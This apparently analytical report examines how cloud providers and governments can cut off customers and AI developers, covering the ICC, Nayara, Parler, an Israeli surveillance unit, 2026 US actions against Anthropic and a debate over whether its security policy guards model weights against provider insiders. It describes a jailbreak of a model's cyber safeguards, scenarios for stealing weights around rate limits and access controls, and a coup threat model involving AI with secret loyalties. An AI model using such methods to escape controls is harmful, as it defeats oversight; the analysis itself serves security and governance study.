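Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". In both versions, Khan lost access to his Microsoft account. The versions differ on Microsoft's role, and Microsoft did not say in its statement who had disconnected him. The case shows that an American president can remove one official of an international body from an American cloud service without going to a judge, although reports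 that Microsoft had shut down the court's email were wrong. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost much more. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost their email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data even though it had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

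European sanctions apply to companies established in the EU and to any business done partly there, so Microsoft faced a real legal risk. But its quick reversal suggests that the sanctions did not clearly require a complete suspension. For eight days, Nayara's access to its systems depended on how Microsoft's lawyers interpreted EU law, although Nayara was not based in the EU.

An AI developer outside the United States could face the same problem on a larger scale. If the US government listed it, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all have to stop serving it, so spreading its models across the three would not protect it. An American developer is much less likely to be listed, because this law targets foreign threats. But its foreign customers and staff could be listed, and its provider might then ask it to remove them.

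### Amazon and Parler

Cloud contracts let a provider suspend customers who break its rules, even without a government order. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this in January 2021 to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account the following night. It cited 98 posts that encouraged violence and said Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

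Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed immediate suspension for breaking the rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. AWS said it would preserve Parler's data and help it move, but Parler stayed offline for about five weeks before returning with another host.

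AWS had good reason to act, since Parler was hosting calls for violence days after a deadly riot, but the contract would have given it much the same power in a less clear case. A social network can move to a small host far more easily than a leading AI developer can, because few companies have enough specialised chips to run the developer's models. Developers that spend billions on computing negotiate their own contracts, and a long notice period is one of the more useful protections they could ask for.

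### What Microsoft could see of an Israeli unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings covered a large share of the calls made in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review.

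On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft's review had examined the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and never the ministry's content. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

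Microsoft could therefore tell how much storage the customer used, where that storage was located and which AI services the customer had bought, but it relied on outsiders to learn what the customer was storing. The limit Smith described was a privacy promise, and he did not say that Microsoft lacked the technical means to look.

In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It acted against the unit only after the press had published specific evidence, and amid protests by its employees. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre and planned to transfer it to AWS, so Microsoft's enforcement of its own rules may not have ended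 the surveillance.

### Providers as a check on developers

Some researchers want providers to use this power more. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that governments could regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply its computing. Only a few companies can rent out enough specialised chips to train a leading model, and they already know who their large customers are and how much computing those customers use.

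The paper proposes that providers protect models and infrastructure from theft, keep records of large customers, verify that customers' activities match what they have told regulators, and limit or cut off service to those who break the rules. For example, a law might require safety tests before anyone trains a model above a certain size. A provider could then estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and report a developer that had not done the tests. It could do this without reading the developer's code or data.

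This is a good argument, because a developer that ignores its own safety policy may otherwise face no outside constraint until it has released a model. A provider can stop a training run within minutes, while a lawsuit might take years. But usage figures show much less about what people do with a finished model, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. The paper acknowledges that developers might evade checks by splitting work among providers or moving it to another country. Developers that build their own data centres would also escape this supervision.

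The three largest providers have a conflict of interest because they compete with their AI customers. Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to be lenient with it and stricter with its rivals.

### Who can press the provider

A provider's power to cut off a dangerous developer is also available to anyone who can put enough pressure on the provider. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) helps explain why this matters. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could do much of this work, which would remove the protection that possible refusals provide. It especially warns about AI systems that are loyal to a few leaders or have secret loyalties, and about small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful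 capabilities.

Their paper is mainly about the heads of AI companies and governments, but the argument extends to cloud providers. If a developer refuses to let a government use its model against political opponents, the government could threaten the provider with the loss of contracts, and the provider could in turn threaten to cut off the developer. The developer might then weaken its own filter, even though no court would have ordered it to. US officials can also press a developer directly, as they did with Anthropic in 2026, but pressure through a provider may attract less public attention.

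A government could also get providers to cut off every developer that refused to cooperate, leaving only one that agreed. That would give a small group the exclusive access the paper warns about, and each cutoff might look like an ordinary contract dispute or sanctions matter.

The two papers are partly compatible. A developer's own leaders might try to seize power, and a provider that could stop their machines would then be a valuable check. But the papers differ on who should decide when a provider stops the machines, and on what evidence. Heim and colleagues' proposal is safest where a law sets the conditions in advance, an independent regulator examines the evidence, and the developer can appeal before it loses service. None of this protected Khan, Nayara, Parler or the Israeli unit. They all lost service before any court or independent regulator had examined the evidence against them.

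## What happened when pressure reached an AI developer in 2026?

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and in June the Commerce Department wanted a stronger safeguard on a new model. Between the two disputes, Anthropic began renting computers from SpaceX, which also competes with it in AI.

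### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

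The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects and sometimes stops harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, that software only scores prompts for risk and can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the military and couldn't directly see what the military did with the model.

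Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

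On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

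Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X. He added that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". At the time, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*, Claude was the only AI model operating inside classified defence systems.

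### A ban that would have reached the cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the US military and rent computers to Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's words would have made each of them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of the computers that run its models and safeguards, without anyone touching its systems or serving a legal order on a provider. Duffy, a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the government conscripted companies including Amazon and Google into its retaliation (Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).

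Hegseth had no legal authority for a ban this broad. The law he first relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a risky supplier from certain national security systems, but it does not let him stop contractors from dealing with that supplier elsewhere. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, compares Hegseth's wording with the American ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. That ban covered contractors' non-government work, but Congress had expressly authorised it.

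The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the letter covered only customers who used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule and that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon also continued their non-defence work with the company. Lockheed Martin, a weapons maker, said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look to other suppliers of language models.

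The Justice Department later accepted the narrow reading in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department said the measures would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work. The § 3252 designation would not even stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

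However, the government never rescinded Hegseth's wider ban and refused to agree to a court order blocking it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, observed that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors. It could therefore enforce the ban quietly by declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud provider would find this very hard to challenge because it might never learn why it had lost a contract.

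The threat frightened many of Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company about it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The three hyperscalers had stronger reasons to stay with Anthropic than these customers did, because they had large legal departments and a great deal of money tied up in the company, and the Pentagon could not easily replace all of them. Their decision to stay is good evidence that they will resist a threat with a weak legal basis, but not that they would resist a valid order.

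### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon's action was the first supply-chain-risk designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

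In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied § 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. Lin held that it targets covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

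The government's reasoning came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test every new model before use. The government then mainly argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to supply sound models in future.

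Michael worried that Anthropic might secretly change a system it supplied, much as a developer might worry about its cloud provider. The technical separation here was good, but it did not settle the dispute. Although the Pentagon could isolate its existing model from Anthropic, it still needed Anthropic to make the next one.

The Washington court considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been fighting Iran since the day after Hegseth's announcement.

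On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier must have bad intentions to be a supply chain risk. The 2018 law covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that to manipulate means simply to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, reports her main objection, which was that the majority's definition covers any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

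If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat an openly stated safeguard as a supply chain risk. The reasoning could also apply to cloud providers, so one that tried to hold the Pentagon to a ban on mass surveillance, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, might be excluded too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors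 supply, but no court has upheld the ban on all commercial activity.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the military may do, and that elected leaders and their appointees should make the remaining decisions. A supplier that can say no during an operation has a veto over it. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. This is the Pentagon's best example, because a commander in combat can't wait for a company's approval.

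Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael cited one incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude. Anthropic took no action over it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Anthropic gave a stronger reason for its limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The company that trains a model knows a lot about where it fails, so Anthropic has a sound basis for saying that Claude is not ready to control weapons. Its surveillance limit depends more on a political judgement that current law is inadequate, which many people may share but which Anthropic was not elected to make.

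But a company can decline a sale without winning that argument. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond this.

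Duffy argues that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the rules for AI in war and domestic surveillance. That would be better than leaving them to private negotiation. Without such rules, a developer's main way to enforce a use limit is to end the contract. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the action against Anthropic and said it had secured similar limits. Asked what would happen if the government broke them, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract. After the action against Anthropic, a developer would have to expect that it might lose far more than the contract was worth by ending it.

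### The Colossus lease

In May 2026, while Lin's order was blocking Hegseth's ban, Anthropic turned to SpaceX, another military contractor, for more computers. *Fortune* reported on 8 May that Anthropic had grown 80-fold in one quarter and was renting Elon Musk's Colossus data centre to cope. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes SpaceX as one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI.

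Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company could reclaim the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic. His remark does not change the lease, whose most relevant term is a 90-day notice period. A right to end the lease after 90 days is much weaker than a right to switch off the machines at once. But if SpaceX can give notice without a reason, it does not need to show that Anthropic has broken any rule.

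Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice. Anthropic would have 90 days, which is enough time to move its models and data, though perhaps not to find as many chips elsewhere. The lease is also very different from Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon.

The pressure is commercial and depends on the shortage of computers. Musk could use it without seeing any of Anthropic's data. He might not even need to give notice, since Anthropic might hesitate to make a decision that would annoy him while it relied on his machines.

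### Amazon's finding and the June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking to release widely, so it gave Fable safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic.

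Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

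On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

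The government used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The legal basis was disputed. The letter cited the department's powers over new technologies essential to national security, and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence agencies. But the department had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely in the cloud is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that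 many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to many other AI services sold through the cloud. A provider that offers a developer's model to its own customers might then need a licence too.

### Where the accounts differ

News organisations agree on the main events of 11 and 12 June but differ on several details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* draws on sources close to both sides. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* carries a *Financial Times* account. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* and Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* mostly combine earlier reports.

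| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Jassy speak to officials? | Thursday 11 June (Herrera and Nolan) | Friday 12 June (The Irish Times) |
| What did he raise? | The Fable jailbreak, and a wider worry about all leading models (Herrera and Nolan) | Broader worries about leading models, not specifically Anthropic (The Irish Times) |
| Did other companies warn the government? | Yes, at least five others (Axios) | Amazon is the only company named as giving a warning (Herrera and Nolan) |
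| When did the 90 minutes begin? | With a phone call at 1 p.m., hours before the letter (Axios) | With the letter, at 5:20 p.m. (The Decoder) |
| Why did Amazon come forward? | The government had asked for its opinion of the model, according to a source quoted by Politico (Nolan) | Jassy brought it up on a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan) |

The 1 p.m. deadline is more likely to be right, because it comes from a source at Anthropic and fits the other reports of a demand before the letter. The accounts of the other companies' involvement are compatible, since a reporter may not have known about every call. If five more companies did warn officials, Amazon's part was less decisive than most headlines suggested.

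Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied these accounts. It said governments often ask a leading cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that it does not share the details. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said another part of the Commerce Department makes such assessments and that no other departments had to approve the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

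### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's defenders say it acted reluctantly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

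Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The *Washington Post* reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the Fable jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

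The government's strongest argument is that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. If the safeguards made Fable safe to sell, a way around them was serious, and waiting several weeks for a repair could have let attackers exploit it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and relatively simple, and that other companies' models could produce the same results. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Anthropic also argued that withdrawing a model over every such finding would stop all developers from releasing new ones. Security experts broadly agreed that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

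Anthropic had notified the government several times before releasing Fable, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. People close to the matter told the *Financial Times* that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved its launch. If so, the department changed its mind quickly, and it should have explained what it had learned since.

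There was good reason to check the jailbreak quickly, but the case for the order is weaker, because it applied to one company although officials had been told that other models had similar abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of risk, but the government did not publish a comparison to support this. The order also used nationality as a stand-in for danger, so its terms barred a British hospital from using Fable but not an American criminal.

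Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the June order met none of those standards.

### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting the first release of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

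The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, so Anthropic may not have regained all its earlier freedom. Politico had reported on 18 June that the two sides were discussing a deal to jointly develop a framework for judging when a jailbreak is seriously dangerous. Such a deal would give the government a lasting say in how Anthropic judges its own safeguards.

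In early June, a presidential order set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Asked in July how the government could make companies take part, Kessler said they now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not. Other developers therefore came under pressure to cooperate even though they had received no letter.

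### How the pressure travelled

There are no reports that a cloud provider used its technical access against Anthropic in any of these episodes, whether to copy its weights, change a filter or stop its machines. The lack of reports is strong evidence that no provider stopped the machines, because customers would have noticed, but weaker evidence that no provider copied data, which customers would not notice.

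The publicly known pressure came through other channels. Hegseth tried to apply commercial pressure by threatening the business of every company that dealt with Anthropic. Musk's remark about Colossus also concerned commerce. The Pentagon's formal designation and Lutnick's letter were direct legal orders, and the letter forced Anthropic to switch off its own models. Encrypting the weights or isolating the machines would not have changed any of this.

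Amazon's influence in June came from information. Its researchers found the jailbreak using prompts, as an ordinary customer could have, and reports do not suggest that they needed Amazon's control of the data centres. But an ordinary customer would not have been on a call with the White House that week, and officials might not have taken a stranger's report so seriously. The warning carried unusual weight because Amazon was a major supplier of Anthropic's computers, one of its largest investors and an early user of Mythos. Nothing shows that Jassy wanted or expected the shutdown.

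A developer could try to prevent this with a contract that bars its provider from discussing the developer's models with officials, but that would protect the public poorly, because a provider that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to report it. Amazon did tell Anthropic. A more reasonable term would require the provider to give the developer its full findings no later than it gives them to a government, so that the developer can respond. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could also have limited the damage by keeping the models running for Americans. But the same ability would make it easier for a government to cut off particular groups.

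In the February dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to remove limits on use, but in the June dispute it wanted Anthropic to strengthen a filter. A developer whose systems prevented any outsider from influencing its safeguards would be better protected against a demand like the first, but harder to correct when its judgement was wrong.

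## Do AI developers' security policies count the provider as a threat?

AI developers publish policies describing which attackers they defend their models against, but these policies seldom mention the companies that host the models. None of the leading developers clearly treats its provider's management as an attacker. The fullest public debate about this gap took place in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

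### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, publicly committed the company to train and release dangerous models only with adequate safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to its Claude Opus 4 model, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 covers: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "basic insiders" and state hackers who are not specifically targeting Anthropic. ASL-3 does not cover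 the most capable hacking groups, insiders who are "sophisticated" or working for a state, or states that target the company.

Anthropic classified insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic did not make clear whether someone who works for another company could be an insider.

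The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new that month. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It explained the change in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

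### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case had four premises:

1. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and it had made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies process Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the number of regions in which Amazon and Google sold access to Claude, and from a partnership with Microsoft that Anthropic had just announced.
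3. A senior executive at any of the three could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. The team might edit an entry log, or divert a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared. Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in the buildings or entry logs that the provider could not alter.
4. A competent team with that much access could copy the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had itself published a report on what would make this very difficult, and data centres did not yet do most of it.

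If all four premises hold, Anthropic could not keep the promise described in the first. Habryka said only that a breach was likely, because he had inferred the other three from public information and knew nothing of Anthropic's private arrangements.

Habryka also considered whether the policy's exclusions covered the providers. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to build attacks on previously unknown software flaws. He thought the providers did not fit this description, because a team with free access to the building would not need such an attack. He also doubted that the list could include Amazon and Google and still be limited to about ten groups.

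Habryka wanted to know whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all, because people who doubted it could then work on other ways of governing AI. He did not think Anthropic had been reckless, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would benefit the world, since companies might race less hard if their rivals could steal the results.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. Clinton answered that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

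His two answers are compatible, but the second greatly weakens the first. If ASL-3 was never meant to stop a provider's executives, a data centre can fully meet the standard even if those executives can still take the weights.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, also said the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its current level. He worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and did not think theft by a cloud company would add much to that danger.

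Karnofsky's argument about the risk in 2025 is good, but it does not settle what Anthropic had promised. The company had put corporate espionage teams on its list without asking whether they would pass the model to terrorists. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic and have its weights in their data centers, so a promise that leaves them out covers much less than it appears to.

Another participant defended the providers by citing Amazon's Nitro design, arguing that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to what is on it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Nitro is good evidence that a lone technician could not steal what is on a server, but in Habryka's scenario the provider's own executives were behind the theft.

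### Who counts as an insider

Most of the dispute was about the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky thought the word naturally included people at partner companies, because everyone with authorised access presents similar security problems, and he cited a US government page on insider threats. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's staff or, at most, contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people and said they agreed with him.

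An informal poll by one side of an argument is weak evidence, but the policy's wording also supports Habryka. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May change on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. That reasoning does not fit a category that includes the staff of three of the world's largest companies.

Karnofsky then narrowed his reading, saying he had taken a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred instead to the systems that process them. On this reading, ASL-3 should stop a provider's employee who can reach the machines but is not authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

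The table shows how much depends on the definition.

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Provider's technician with access to the machines | Provider's executive who orders a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people, if they have access to systems that process weights (Habryka) | Covered by ASL-3 | Covered, as corporate espionage |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems (the footnote's wording, extended to partners) | Not covered | Not covered |
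| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves (Karnofsky's later reading) | Covered, unless authorised | Covered, unless authorised |

Anthropic's defence changed during the discussion. The company first argued that it had never promised to stop its providers. Under Karnofsky's later reading, it had promised to stop most of their staff and was keeping that promise. Outsiders could check the first claim by reading the policy, but to check the second they would need details of data-centre security that Anthropic would not discuss.

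The definitions also cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Another commenter pointed out that hackers often get in by taking over an insider's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of a company's technical staff, the company will struggle to be highly protected against ordinary criminals too.

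Karnofsky conceded that he was not confident his reading was the usual one, and said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. Habryka accepted that an attempted theft was unlikely, that Anthropic's reading was not wholly inconsistent, and that it might exclude only tens of outsiders. He also thought it could be reasonable not to defend against large American competitors, as long as this was written in the policy. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his interpretation.

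Habryka made the stronger argument about the policy's wording. He showed that a careful reader could not tell whether the policy covered the provider, and that two senior people at Anthropic explained it differently. He did not show that Anthropic was in breach, because that depends on whether a provider's team could extract the weights, and neither side published evidence about the machines that run Claude.

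### What Anthropic asks of its providers

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet ASL-3 in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. Anthropic's list of required partner controls includes multi-factor login, code review by several people, audit logs, checks for software tampering, protection against insiders, and access approval for model deployments. According to Anthropic, by July 2026 its contracts also required vendors that host its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications.

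These requirements are sensible, but they rely on the provider to police its own staff. They should hinder a technician who tries to copy the weights, but they do little to restrain the managers who operate the controls. Anthropic's 2025 report lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as one way into the company's supply chain, so it treats the provider there as another possible victim.

Two of the controls that Anthropic runs itself are also weaker against a provider than against other attackers. One requires employees who need the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This control applies only to requests made through Anthropic's own system, and a provider that copied memory from beneath that system would not need to make one.

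The other control limits how fast data can leave the places where Anthropic keeps its weights. The file is so large that a slow connection makes it hard to steal unnoticed. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief copying them at one megabyte per second would need more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to react. At a hundred megabytes per second, the theft would take less than three hours. Anthropic called the control preliminary in 2025 and has not published its limits. It is a clever defence against an outside hacker because it should work even after the hacker has broken into much else. But a provider runs the network and storage beneath the customer's systems, so it might be able to copy the file inside its own building without using the connection that Anthropic limits.

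### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version has no clause on third-party environments and no longer divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 exclusions presumably still apply to them. Karnofsky had hoped the next version would clarify the definition, but Anthropic removed it.

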